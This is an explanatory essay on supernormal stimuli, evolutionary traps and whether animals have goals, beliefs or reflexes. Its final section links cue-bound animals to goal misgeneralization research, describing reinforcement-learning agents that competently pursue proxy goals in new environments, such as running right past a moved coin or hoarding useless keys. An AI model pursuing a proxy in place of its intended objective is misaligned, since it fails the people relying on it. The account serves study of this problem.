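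In an invented example, a host breeds five times, a cuckoo takes one nest in five, and each normal brood produces 4 young. A bird that accepts any chick raises 16 young on average. A bird that correctly learns to recognize its own chicks in its first brood can reject later cuckoo chicks and nest again, raising perhaps 1 extra chick each time, for an average of 17.6 over its life. But one bird in five learns the wrong chick and raises none, so although learning helps most birds, learners average only 14.1 young, fewer than birds that accept any chick.

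The model works only if hosts have to learn to recognise their own young. *Ejecting chick cheats* points out that in many host species, birds breeding for the first time already reject foreign eggs. A host that recognised its own chicks without learning would not risk learning the wrong ones.

Some hosts do reject cuckoo chicks. Attisano, Sato and colleagues (2018), in *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system*, studied the fan-tailed gerygone, a small songbird in New Caledonia. Cuckoos had laid in 30 of the 190 nests in the study. The parents always accepted the cuckoo egg, but they usually threw out the cuckoo chick within a day of hatching and never threw out their own. Telling the chicks apart by sight is hard because gerygone chicks can be bright or dark, and the two kinds differ more from each other than the cuckoo chick differs from the kind it resembles.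 Parents that judged by appearance alone should make mistakes, so they probably use other cues as well.

Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, argues that most hosts accept foreign chicks because they seldom meet any. Birds of nearly every group have abilities they could use to recognise a foreign chick. But hosts that throw out cuckoo eggs are left with few cuckoo chicks, so selection for recognising them is weak. Grim therefore expects chick rejection mainly in hosts that accept the eggs, as gerygones do. Dunnocks are hard to explain this way because they accept both eggs and chicks. They may not have had time to evolve a defence, but this is hard to test.

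### A chick that sounds like a brood

Reed warblers that accept a cuckoo chick bring it about as much food as they bring a whole brood of their own, and its begging calls help explain why. Davies and two colleagues replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo, and the parents brought it less food than they would a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, they fed the substitute chick as much as they would a cuckoo. The calls of a whole warbler brood had the same effect. A single warbler chick calls about once every three seconds, a brood about 3.6 times a second, and one cuckoo about 5.6 times a second.

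The cuckoo's red mouth seems to matter much less. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of the hosts' own chicks, and robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave them no extra food. In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) found that reed warblers combine what they see with what they hear. A cuckoo chick shows them only one open mouth but compensates by calling rapidly.

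The call is therefore exaggerated for a single chick, but it is not clearly supernormal, since it draws about as much food as a normal brood does. Davies suggests that stimulating the parents further might not benefit the chick, because they may be unable to sustain a higher feeding rate.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested whether cuckoo calls also work on barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. Over three breeding seasons in north-eastern China, they played calls from a speaker near swallow nests and counted feeding visits for an hour at a time. Neither parent fed the chicks more often in response to cuckoo calls. Males fed them less often when they heard cuckoos raised by reed warblers or by swallows than when they heard swallow chicks or nothing. Females fed them less often only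 when they heard cuckoos raised by reed warblers.

This is evidence against the idea that the call makes any parent work harder, but the test had weaknesses. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, all the calls of swallow-raised cuckoos came from one chick, and the silent hour always came first. The calls of the swallows' own chicks did not consistently change feeding compared with silence, so swallows may respond weakly to recordings in general. The call does work on some birds that aren't cuckoo hosts. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which cuckoo calls led North American red-winged blackbirds to bring more food than cowbird calls did.

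### Beetles and beer bottles

An evolutionary trap arises when a change in the environment makes a once-useful cue lead animals to a harmful choice. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of a large Australian jewel beetle were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females, and their rows of small bumps reflected light much as a female's pitted wing cases do. A nearby wine bottle, which was a different brown and had no bumps, attracted no males. Males stayed on the beer bottles until someone removed them, and ants were biting one male.

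Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, tested whether shininess attracts a related beetle. They hung pairs of blue traps, one glossy and one matte, near flowering eucalyptus trees. In sunshine, a glossy trap had a 51 per cent chance of catching at least one male, compared with 14 per cent for a matte trap. There was no reliable difference under cloud, when a glossy surface hardly flashes. The total catches in sunshine were much closer, at 62 beetles in glossy traps and 54 in matte ones, so some matte traps must have caught many beetles.

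The researchers also stuck painted model beetles on the trees. Glossy models attracted about 1.3 beetles in ten minutes and matte ones 0.6, but gloss made no difference to whether a beetle tried to mate once it arrived. Franklin and colleagues think gloss probably also explains why beetles are attracted to beer bottles, though it can't be the whole explanation if the wine bottle was also shiny.

Before there were bottles, a male beetle that tried to mate with anything large, brown and shiny would rarely have made a mistake. Bottles made mistakes more likely and more harmful, so selection should favor a stricter rule. Such traps should therefore be short-lived, and some are. *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* cites urban moths that have evolved to be less attracted to artificial light.

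Whether a population escapes an evolutionary trap depends partly on whether any of its members already inherit a better response. In *Trapped by habitat choice* (Mortier and Bonte, 2020), spider mites from a laboratory population still chose cucumber over tomato after ten generations of selection on their choice of host plant, although cucumber was by then the worse choice.

A population's size also affects whether it survives a false cue. Suppose 10 animals in a population of 1,000 ignore the cue and pass this on to their young. In each generation, the animals that respond to the cue halve in number, while those that ignore it increase by half. The total falls to 510, 270, 158, 113 and 107, then starts to rise. A population of 100 with one such animal would fall to about 11, and if that animal died early, the population would disappear. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in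 the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* describes this initial decline as the demographic cost of selection. The worse the animals' inherited traits fit the new conditions, the steeper the decline.

A misleading cue is harder to escape if the animal still needs it. Many aquatic insects find water by its horizontally polarised reflections, and asphalt reflects light in a similar way. Lamps on bridges draw these insects up to the road, where they lay their eggs on the asphalt. An insect that ignored polarised light would avoid the road but might also miss the river. People can help by placing lamps close to the water, which can attract the insects back down to it.

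### One cue or several?

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes detection from robust tracking. A detection system ties a response to one cue. An animal that tracks something robustly can recognise it by several cues, so it still responds correctly when one is missing or misleading. Harvester ants are an example of detection. They carry dead nestmates out of the nest, and in 1958 Edward O. Wilson and two colleagues found that they would also remove live, struggling ants daubed with oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off.

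Sterelny argues that detection is good enough when a cue is easy to perceive and reliably accompanies the target. Ants that smell of oleic acid, for example, are normally dead, and no other animal regularly puts it on live ones. Predators, prey, rivals and parasites are different, because they can gain by hiding a cue or imitating it. Sterelny calls environments where this happens hostile and expects them to favour robust tracking, since an animal that uses several cues is harder to deceive.

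Brood parasites offer some support for this. According to *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, hosts of the cuckoos with the most convincing eggs reject 60 to 100 per cent of foreign eggs, while hosts of cuckoos with less convincing eggs reject 0 to 40 per cent. Egg mimicry and the hosts' ability to recognise foreign eggs have apparently improved together. Gerygones seem to have gone further and use several cues to identify their chicks.

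Using several cues is not enough by itself to prevent deception, though. Reed warblers use both sight and sound to judge how much food to bring, and cuckoo chicks still fool them. If the effects of two cues add up, as in heterogeneous summation, an impostor can make up for a weak cue by exaggerating the other. To be harder to deceive, the warbler would have to treat a mismatch between the cues, such as hearing four chicks but seeing one mouth, as a warning.

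A hostile environment can also favour a very crude response. A mouse that runs from every dark shape overhead wastes some time, but it may be killed if it waits for a second cue. Robust tracking should therefore evolve where false alarms and missed threats both do serious harm and the animal has time to check.

### Does selection favour true perception?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman uses the beer-bottle beetles to argue for a much stronger conclusion. Selection favours perceptions that lead to useful behaviour, and in Hoffman's view these need not resemble the world at all. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help us use a file without showing what happens inside the computer.

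Usefulness and accuracy can conflict. Suppose an animal drinks from pools with six levels of salt, whose values to it are 0, 4, 10, 10, 4 and 0, and its eye can send only two signals. If one signal means "levels 1 to 3" and the other means "levels 4 to 6", the signals preserve the order of the pools, but the average value is 4.7 for both, so they don't help the animal choose. If one signal means "level 3 or 4" and the other means "anything else", the animal can always pick a pool worth 10. It can no longer tell the freshest pool from the saltiest, but it leaves more offspring. Hoffman and colleagues found similar results in evolutionary simulations. In 2021 they published a theorem in which a strategy that estimates only payoffs does better than one that first estimates the true state of the world.

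The theorem considers only one kind of truth-seeking strategy, which picks the most likely state and acts as if that state were certain. An animal that kept track of the other possibilities, and weighed each by its payoff, would do just as well as one that estimated payoffs directly.

Another objection is that animals use the same perceptions for many purposes. Suppose that the animal sometimes needs fresh water, so that the six pools are worth 10, 10, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and sometimes needs salt, so that these values are reversed. For each of these needs, the eye that preserves order yields an average of 8 and the other eye 5. If these two needs and the earlier one are equally common, the order-preserving eye averages 6.9 and the other 6.7. In simulations that Marlene Berke and colleagues reported in 2022, selection favoured accurate perception when an agent's goals kept changing but its perceptual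 system stayed the same.

The signal for "level 3 or 4" is also true whenever the eye works properly, even though it leaves out a great deal. Likewise, a beetle that responds to gloss is responding to a real property of the bottle. It makes a mistake because gloss used to accompany females and now accompanies bottles as well.

Critics also ask how Hoffman can rely on evidence about beetles and bottles if perception reveals so little about the world. Hoffman replies that his argument depends only on the abstract mathematics of selection, not on facts about particular animals. That may protect the theorem, but then the beetles can't be evidence for it. We know the beetles make a mistake only because we can perceive the difference between a beetle and a bottle.

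## Does the animal have a wrong goal, a mistaken belief or only a reflex?

It isn't obvious what goes wrong when a male jewel beetle tries to mate with a beer bottle. He may be looking for a female and mistake the bottle for one. He may be looking for something large, brown and shiny, in which case the bottle is what he was looking for. Or the sight of the bottle may trigger mating movements even though he isn't looking for anything.

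An animal has a mistaken belief if it seeks the target and mistakes something else for it. It has a wrong goal if it seeks the cue itself, so that an imitation gives it what it seeks. The goal is wrong only in that reaching it no longer brings the benefit that made the response useful. The animal has only a reflex if the cue triggers a movement and the animal isn't seeking any result. A reflex in this sense can be elaborate, like the sequence of movements a spider uses to build a web.

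The philosopher Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it believes, and vice versa. A beetle that wants females and mistakes the bottle for one will behave just like a beetle that wants shiny things and correctly believes the bottle is shiny. Watching the beetle on the bottle can't distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter has to change something.

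### What each explanation predicts

A gull chick may peck at a striped rod, though the target is a parent with food. For a chick seeking that target, the result that matters is getting fed. An experimenter could ensure that pecking never brings food, make the food unattractive, or make the food depend on a different action.

| Change | Mistaken belief | Wrong goal | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecking the rod never brings food | Stops once the chick has learned this | Continues | Continues, apart from habituation |
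| The food becomes unattractive | Pecking drops at once | No change | No change |
| The chick must turn away from the rod to get food | Learns to turn away | Keeps approaching the rod | Keeps pecking |
| The chick must step on a pedal to see the rod | Learns to step on it, if it expects food from the rod | Learns to step on it | Doesn't learn |

No single row of the table is enough to distinguish a wrong goal, a mistaken belief and a reflex. A chick that stops pecking a useless rod may have learned that no food is coming, or it may have got used to the rod. Feeding the chick to make food less attractive is also a poor test, because hunger can strengthen a reflex too. Tinbergen's model adds motivation to external features, so a full stomach would lower the total even if the chick expected nothing. The experimenter has to spoil one food and leave another alone instead.

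The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, argue that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it brings about a result and a desire for that result. They say the experiments have to be unnatural because evolution has fitted reflexes to an animal's usual surroundings, where they look rational. Only an arrangement that the species has never encountered can distinguish a reflex from an action based on belief and desire.

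A test can also miss a goal that an animal has. Anthony Dickinson and a colleague trained hungry rats to work for sugar solution, then tested them when they were thirsty. The rats worked differently only if they had already had a chance to drink the solution and eat food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who tested only rats without that experience would have concluded that they had no goal, when in fact they hadn't learned what the solution was worth to them when thirsty.

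### The goose without an egg

Lorenz and Tinbergen published their study of egg-rolling in the greylag goose in 1938. When a goose on her nest notices an egg outside it, she looks at the egg, looks away and looks back before she stretches out her neck, according to *Konrad Lorenz*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook. She then puts the underside of her bill against the far side of the egg and pulls it towards her chest, steering it with small sideways movements.

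When the experimenters took the egg away partway through the retrieval, the goose kept drawing her bill in until it reached the nest, but the sideways movements stopped. The goose needs an egg only to start the drawing-in, while the sideways corrections depend on her continuously feeling the egg against her bill. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in Macmillan's biology textbook that the response can't be broken down into smaller subunits, since one subunit stopped while the other continued.

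When the egg slips away, the goose often keeps drawing her bill in towards the nest. We would expect her to stop and look for the egg if the whole movement were guided by the goal of getting it into the nest, or only of feeling something egg-like against her bill. So the drawing-in looks like a reflex.

A rival explanation comes from control theory, the study of systems that act to keep some quantity at a set value. The online demonstration *Fixed Action Pattern* has people use a mouse to keep a cursor on a target, then secretly disconnects the mouse. For a while, people continue the movements that would have kept the cursor on target, and so does a simple computer model that is plainly pursuing a goal. The goose might likewise be trying to keep the egg pressed against her bill and take a moment to respond when the egg is gone.

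This is a fair warning against reading too much into a movement that continues for a second or so. It also suggests filming the goose's bill to see how it moves once the pressure on it disappears. A goose that is trying to keep up the pressure should change her movement, perhaps by pulling in faster to catch up with the egg, whereas a preset movement should finish at its usual speed. Both explanations allow the sideways corrections to stop, so their stopping doesn't help us choose between them.

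Neither explanation covers why the goose began retrieving the egg. People swallow by reflex once a drink reaches the back of the throat, but they may have crossed the room because they wanted the drink. The goose could similarly want her egg back and have only one rather inflexible way of getting it. An experimenter could test this by letting her recover the egg another way, such as pushing a lever that rolls it in, and seeing whether she learns to do it.

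### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists most often use a test called outcome devaluation. An animal first learns to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive in a separate setting, and finally lets the animal press the lever again without delivering any food. The experimenter withholds the food because if spoiled food followed each press, the animal could learn from the bad experience to stop pressing, whether or not it had been pressing to get the food.

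One way to make an animal want a food less is to let it fill up on that food. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to drink either the flavour they had been earning or another flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. General fullness can't explain the difference, because the mice drank before both tests. The other way is to make the animal ill after it eats the food. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes giving rats two foods on alternate days and injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after one food and harmless saline after the other.

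Animals can pass the test early in training and fail it later. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats pressed a lever that slid into the cage at the start of each trial. After one session, they pressed less if they had just had plenty of the reward, but after six sessions they no longer did. Psychologists call such a response a habit. A stimulus triggers it regardless of the result, as in a reflex, but the rat learned the connection from experience.

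A rat can even behave both ways within a few minutes. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing a lever after the experimenters had spoiled the food, but visited the food tray less. The rats had evidently learned that the food was bad, but this knowledge affected only their visits to the tray. Whether the rat wants the food is therefore too coarse a question.

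Devaluation would be a good test of the famous sign stimuli, but the classic experiments with dummies didn't include it. The test needs a result that the animal regularly gets and that an experimenter can spoil. This is straightforward with a gull chick and its food but would be much harder with a goose and her egg.

### Pecks that cancel the food

If a small disc, called a key, lights up just before food arrives, a pigeon will start to peck the key even though it would get the food anyway. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the first such experiment, by the psychologists Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins, in which 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at least once in 160 trials. Most started between trials 20 and 40.

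In 1969 David and Harriet Williams added a rule that any peck at the lit key turned it off and cancelled the food, so a pigeon could eat every time by not pecking the key. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that only one of the pigeons collected more than 90 per cent of the available food. The others kept pecking and lost a good deal of it.

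This looks like strong evidence for a reflex, but the pigeons may just have been slow to learn the rule. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that the food they occasionally got might be enough to sustain a false belief that approaching food works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon over 40 trials. It pecked a lot and got nothing, so the light stopped being a sign of food and the pecking died away. Once it stopped pecking, food followed the light again and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice. Its pecking returned after holding back had brought food, when a bird that understood the rule should have kept holding back.

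Even so, pigeons respond somewhat to whether pecking cancels the food. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same birds trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and trials with a white key, where pecks made no difference. They matched the two so that food followed both colours equally often. If only the pairing of light and food mattered, the birds should have pecked both keys equally, but they pecked the red one less.

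*Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972), a companion paper, suggests where that influence acts. It measured how long the beak stayed on the key. The birds' early pecks were short whatever the procedure. Reward changed how often the birds made long pecks but not how often they made short ones. Short pecks seem to be part of the pigeon's normal feeding behavior and triggered directly by food, while long pecks depend on their results. Counting pecks without timing them would therefore combine a reflex and a goal-directed action into one number.

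Lesaint and colleagues built this kind of mixture into a computer model. One part of it learns what each action leads to and plans accordingly. The other learns only how strongly each object goes with food, and pulls the bird towards the most promising one. A simplified version, in which holding back counts as zero, is

attraction of pecking = *w* × (value of the lit key) + (1 − *w*) × (planned value of pecking)

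where *w* is the weight of the simpler part. With made-up numbers, let the lit key be worth 8 and the planned value of pecking be −10, because it loses a meal. If *w* is 0.9, pecking scores 6.2 and the bird pecks. If *w* is 0.2, it scores −6.4 and the bird holds back. The first bird's pecks cancel its food, which lowers the value of the key. Once that value is below about 1.1, the bird stops pecking, food arrives, and the value starts to climb again. This is the cycle that Heyes and Dickinson described.

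The model was also meant to explain conflicting results. In 2006 Federico Sanabria and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the pigeons largely stopped pecking. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that those birds happened to have a low *w*. That is possible, but the researchers adjusted the weights by hand to fit each laboratory's results, and the procedures also differed, since a peck didn't turn off the light in the 2006 experiment.

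When a second, harmless key lit up at the same time, the 1969 pigeons moved most of their pecks to it, and they switched again after the experimenters swapped the keys' roles. A bird could do this without planning. Food always follows a peck at the harmless key and never follows a peck at the other one, so the harmless key soon becomes more attractive.

### Running after a cup that runs away

Chicks have a similar problem with food that moves. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a long, narrow alley with a familiar food cup. A machine tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking a little further than usual. For the other half, it moved twice as far as they did, so it got further away when they approached it and closer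 when they walked away.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far | Cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the chick could see | 94% of trials successful | 22% |
| Only the cup | 99% | 35% |

The chicks had 100 trials over ten days. Many chased the cup to the end of the alley, some so fast that they slipped and fell. With the machine switched off, all the groups reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks could walk well enough and were hungry enough to reach it.

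According to the table of predictions, a chick that seeks food should learn to walk away. Heyes and Dickinson take failures to learn this as evidence that the approach doesn't rest on a belief about what approaching does. Hershberger concluded almost the opposite, that the chicks had an intention and the machine kept them from fulfilling it. On his account, a chick intends to see the cup grow larger and automatically moves in the way that normally makes that happen. When the arrangement is reversed, this movement makes the cup look smaller, so the chick keeps moving the wrong way, like a miswired thermostat that heats a room because it is too hot.

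So failure to learn a new action may mean that an animal has no goal, or that it has one but can't change how it pursues it. One of Hershberger's chicks got round this difficulty by keeping its head up, facing the wall and sidestepping until it reached a piece of glittering tape above the cup, then putting its head down to eat. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. If it looked down too early, it chased the cup like the others. The chick could get the food another way, but apparently only while the sight of the cup wasn't controlling its movement.

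A cat's hunting also looks like a single pursuit but is made up of separate parts. In *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, Cofnas (2016) repeats Lorenz's description of a cat shut in a room with one live mouse after another. The cat first stalks, catches, kills and eats the mice, then kills a few more without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and finally only stalks them. Each stage has its own appetite, which can run out while the appetites for earlier stages remain. In the wild the stages lead to a meal often enough that we would say the cat is after food, but a cat that stalks with no interest in eating seems to be after the stalking itself.

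### What does the frog's signal mean?

Philosophers have argued about a related problem for decades, usually using the example of a frog that snaps at both passing flies and small lead pellets. Certain nerve cells in its visual system fire in both cases, and philosophers disagree about whether the firing means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". The frog is wrong about the pellet if the firing means "food", but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing", even though the pellet doesn't feed it.

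According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the theories in this dispute use biological function to explain how a mental state can be right or wrong. A signal can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can. If the frog's signal instead meant whatever causes it, it would also mean pellets, and the frog could never be wrong. The theories face a problem, however, because the signal's function can be described in more than one way.

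Karen Neander holds that the signal from the frog's prey-detecting cells means "small, dark, moving thing", or more exactly whatever combination of features the cells have the function of responding to. This is how physiologists explain what the cells do. The signal can still be wrong on this view, because damage can make the cells respond to the wrong things, as happened to the toads that snapped at Ewert's hand. One objection is that small dark things were no use to the frog's ancestors unless they were edible. Neander can reply that being edible explains why the cells helped those ancestors, but it can't make the cells fire, because the frog's eye can't detect a fly's food value.

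Ruth Millikan starts instead with the part of the frog that uses the signal. In Cofnas's summary of the theory, a signal represents the conditions that its user needs in order to do its job. Snapping and swallowing do their job of feeding the frog only if there is food in front of it. So the signal means "food", and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Critics object that the frog can't tell food from pellets, and that feeding also depends on many other conditions, such as the fly not being poisonous. Millikan answers the first objection by arguing that a signal can be about something the animal detects poorly. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Most of these alarms may be false, but the slap is still about danger, because fleeing is useful only when there is danger.

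Fred Dretske used an even simpler creature, a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull it north and therefore down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that can kill it. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed. If someone moves a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, it swims up towards the oxygen. Cofnas, following Millikan, says that it misrepresents where the safe water is. Dretske pointed out that we could equally say that it represents magnetic north correctly and is in the wrong hemisphere.

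Dretske thought that we have no good reason to choose when a creature is this simple. The case is different for an animal that can recognise the same thing in several ways and learn new ones, because its cues keep changing while the thing stays the same. He later argued that a state counts as a belief that explains behaviour only if the individual has learned to act on it because of what it indicates. On this view, a frog's inborn snap isn't the result of a belief. This seems too strict, since a state could have exactly the same effects in two animals and be a belief only in the one that learned to act on it. Dretske could accept that and reply that selection explains why frogs in general snap, whereas a belief should explain why a particular frog does.

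Jerry Fodor objected to the whole approach, arguing that natural selection can't make the frog's signal mean "fly" rather than "small dark moving thing". In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were nearly always flies, so a mechanism for catching flies and a mechanism for catching moving dots would have caught the same things and left the same number of offspring. Selection depends on how many flies a frog eats, however we describe them.

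A standard reply uses a child's toy described by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Balls of different sizes fall through a series of holes, and only the smallest, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since their colour has no effect on whether they get through. Two features can therefore always occur together even though only one of them affects what is selected.

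That deals with features that have no effect, but in the frog's case both candidates have one. A fly's darkness and movement make the cells fire, and its food value keeps the frog alive. These are successive links in one causal chain, and the toy gives no rule for choosing between them. Neander chooses the darkness and movement, and Millikan chooses the food value. Each has a reason, and no fact about frogs seems to settle the disagreement.

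*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites fourteen works that try to solve this problem. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner sees a persistent tension in theories like Dretske's between giving a signal a definite meaning and leaving room for it to be wrong. Buckner's alternative is to look at what the animal does next. If it can notice that the outcome wasn't what it expected, and changes its response to do better, the direction of the change is a guide to what it was trying to represent. A toad that refuses bumblebees after a few stings has corrected itself in this way. If a frog kept swallowing pellets, we would have no reason to think that it had meant "food".

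### The chick, the stickleback, the gull and the gosling

A gull chick's first pecks look most like a reflex. It pecks before it has had food from a bill, so it can't have learned what pecking brings. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, showed in domestic chicks that such movements can be present without practice. They put food into the beaks of one group by hand, so those chicks had never pecked at food. They always gave another group water the same way, so those chicks had never dipped their beaks in water, though they could peck at dry mash from partway through the experiment. A key then lit up before each delivery of food or water, and touching the key cancelled that delivery.

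When food followed the light, four chicks pecked the key 137 times and made three drinking movements at it. When water followed the light, four others made 142 drinking movements and pecked five times. Chicks that got sand ignored the key. The chicks that got food or water had learned which light to respond to, but they had not learned the movements from experience. The counts are consistent with a chick mistaking the dry key for water when it "drinks" from it, but also with the light simply having become a trigger for drinking.

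Older gull chicks are probably a mixed case. Black-headed gull chicks lose interest in a red bill that brings no food, which we wouldn't expect if red were all they wanted. That doesn't prove they peck in order to eat, because a trigger can also lose its power when food stops following it. A better test would be to spoil one kind of food and then see whether the chicks still peck at the bill.

Stickleback behavior is harder to explain as a simple reflex. Tinbergen found that a male's response to a model depends on the model's posture and on whose territory he is in. Reflexes that depend on the situation could still produce this behavior. But Piet Sevenster found that males would learn to swim through a ring for the chance to fight a rival or court a female. No rival was in view to trigger the swimming, so the males must have been seeking something, which could have been a rival, a red thing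 or the fight itself. Offering a red dummy behind one ring and a live but pale male behind another would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The evidence is thinnest for the brooding gull. The gull that alternately sat on a red wooden egg and pecked it doesn't seem to have had one settled belief about the object, and two competing responses describe its behaviour well enough. Gulls' preference for giant eggs doesn't settle the question either. Cofnas would say that the gull represents the giant egg as an especially clear example of an egg, but a gull that just likes large speckled things would also choose it, and so would one in which larger eggs trigger a stronger movement. Nor can we easily test whether a gull sits on eggs in order to get a chick, since the chick is weeks away and we have no way to make the gull want it less temporarily.

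The imprinted gosling is different again, because following clearly isn't just a reflex. Most of the evidence comes from domestic chicks, which will step on a pedal to bring a moving object into view. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) raised chicks with a red plastic cylinder, then put each one in a corridor where it could see the cylinder through a small barred window but had to turn its back on the cylinder to get out. The chicks left by side openings and then turned towards the cylinder, although they could no longer see it. The blog post *Wood's new preprint on object permanence* describes an experiment in which all eight chicks that had imprinted on a virtual object spent more time near the screen that would have been hiding it.

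The chick is seeking something, and can do so when no cue is in sight. It is better described as having a wrong goal, in that it wants the cylinder itself or things like it, than as wanting its mother and mistaking the cylinder for her. Nothing in its behaviour suggests a separate idea of a mother that the cylinder fails to match. Spalding's chick kept running back to people even when its real mother was nearby.

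Even this may hold for only one response at a time. Cofnas describes mallard drakes that grew up with greylag goose parents and mallard siblings. As adults they flocked with mallards and courted geese. It would be odd to ask whether such a drake believes he is a goose. He learned which birds to fly with from his siblings and which to court from his parents. With a mallard mother, he would have learned to do both with mallards.

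## Would a cue-bound animal count as a case of goal misgeneralization?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in an environment, and training adjusts it in small steps so that it earns more reward. An agent that does well in training may still do badly in a new environment. Researchers call this capability misgeneralization if the agent acts incompetently there, and goal misgeneralization if it stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal. A gull chick pecking hard at a painted stick looks like an example of goal misgeneralization, but whether it counts as one depends on what we say the chick is supposed to do.

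### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The paper defines it as occurring when an agent earns little of its training reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues give two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, since otherwise it may memorise a sequence of moves. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective during training but not in the new environment. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended objective.

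To make "acts capably" more exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. One treats the path as an attempt to reach some goal and averages over a list of possible goals. The other treats it as the output of a device without a goal and averages over possible devices. The agent counts as goal-directed if

*p*(path | some goal) > *p*(path | some device)

In a test on a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path leading to where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

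The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) covers any learning system but adds a requirement. In the new setting, the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal, fail to achieve it, and behave consistently with some other goal. A system counts as capable if a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task. It doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want anything, and its behaviour may be consistent with several goals at once.

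In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following, although it lost reward at the wrong spheres and could observe the loss. This was goal misgeneralization. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was capability misgeneralization.

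Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that neither definition specifies how low the reward has to be. To judge harm, they propose comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. An agent can fall well short of the best possible result and still leave things better than they would have been without it.

### A coin, some keys and a yellow line

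The best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then collect them anywhere.

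Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. "Go right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go where the coin used to be". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this case to explain goal misgeneralization, but its statement that the agent went to the coin's original location isn't quite right.

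In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had.

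A third experiment confounded colour with shape. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find out why agents trained to reach a yellow line had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They found that the original test had favoured the gem, because shrinking the images for the agent hid lines about half the time and gems only a fifth of the time. Colour also mattered. The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object showed up in both the red grid and the green one. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one,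 many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. These agents had probably learned to find the yellow line through the green grid, where a green line looks much the same.

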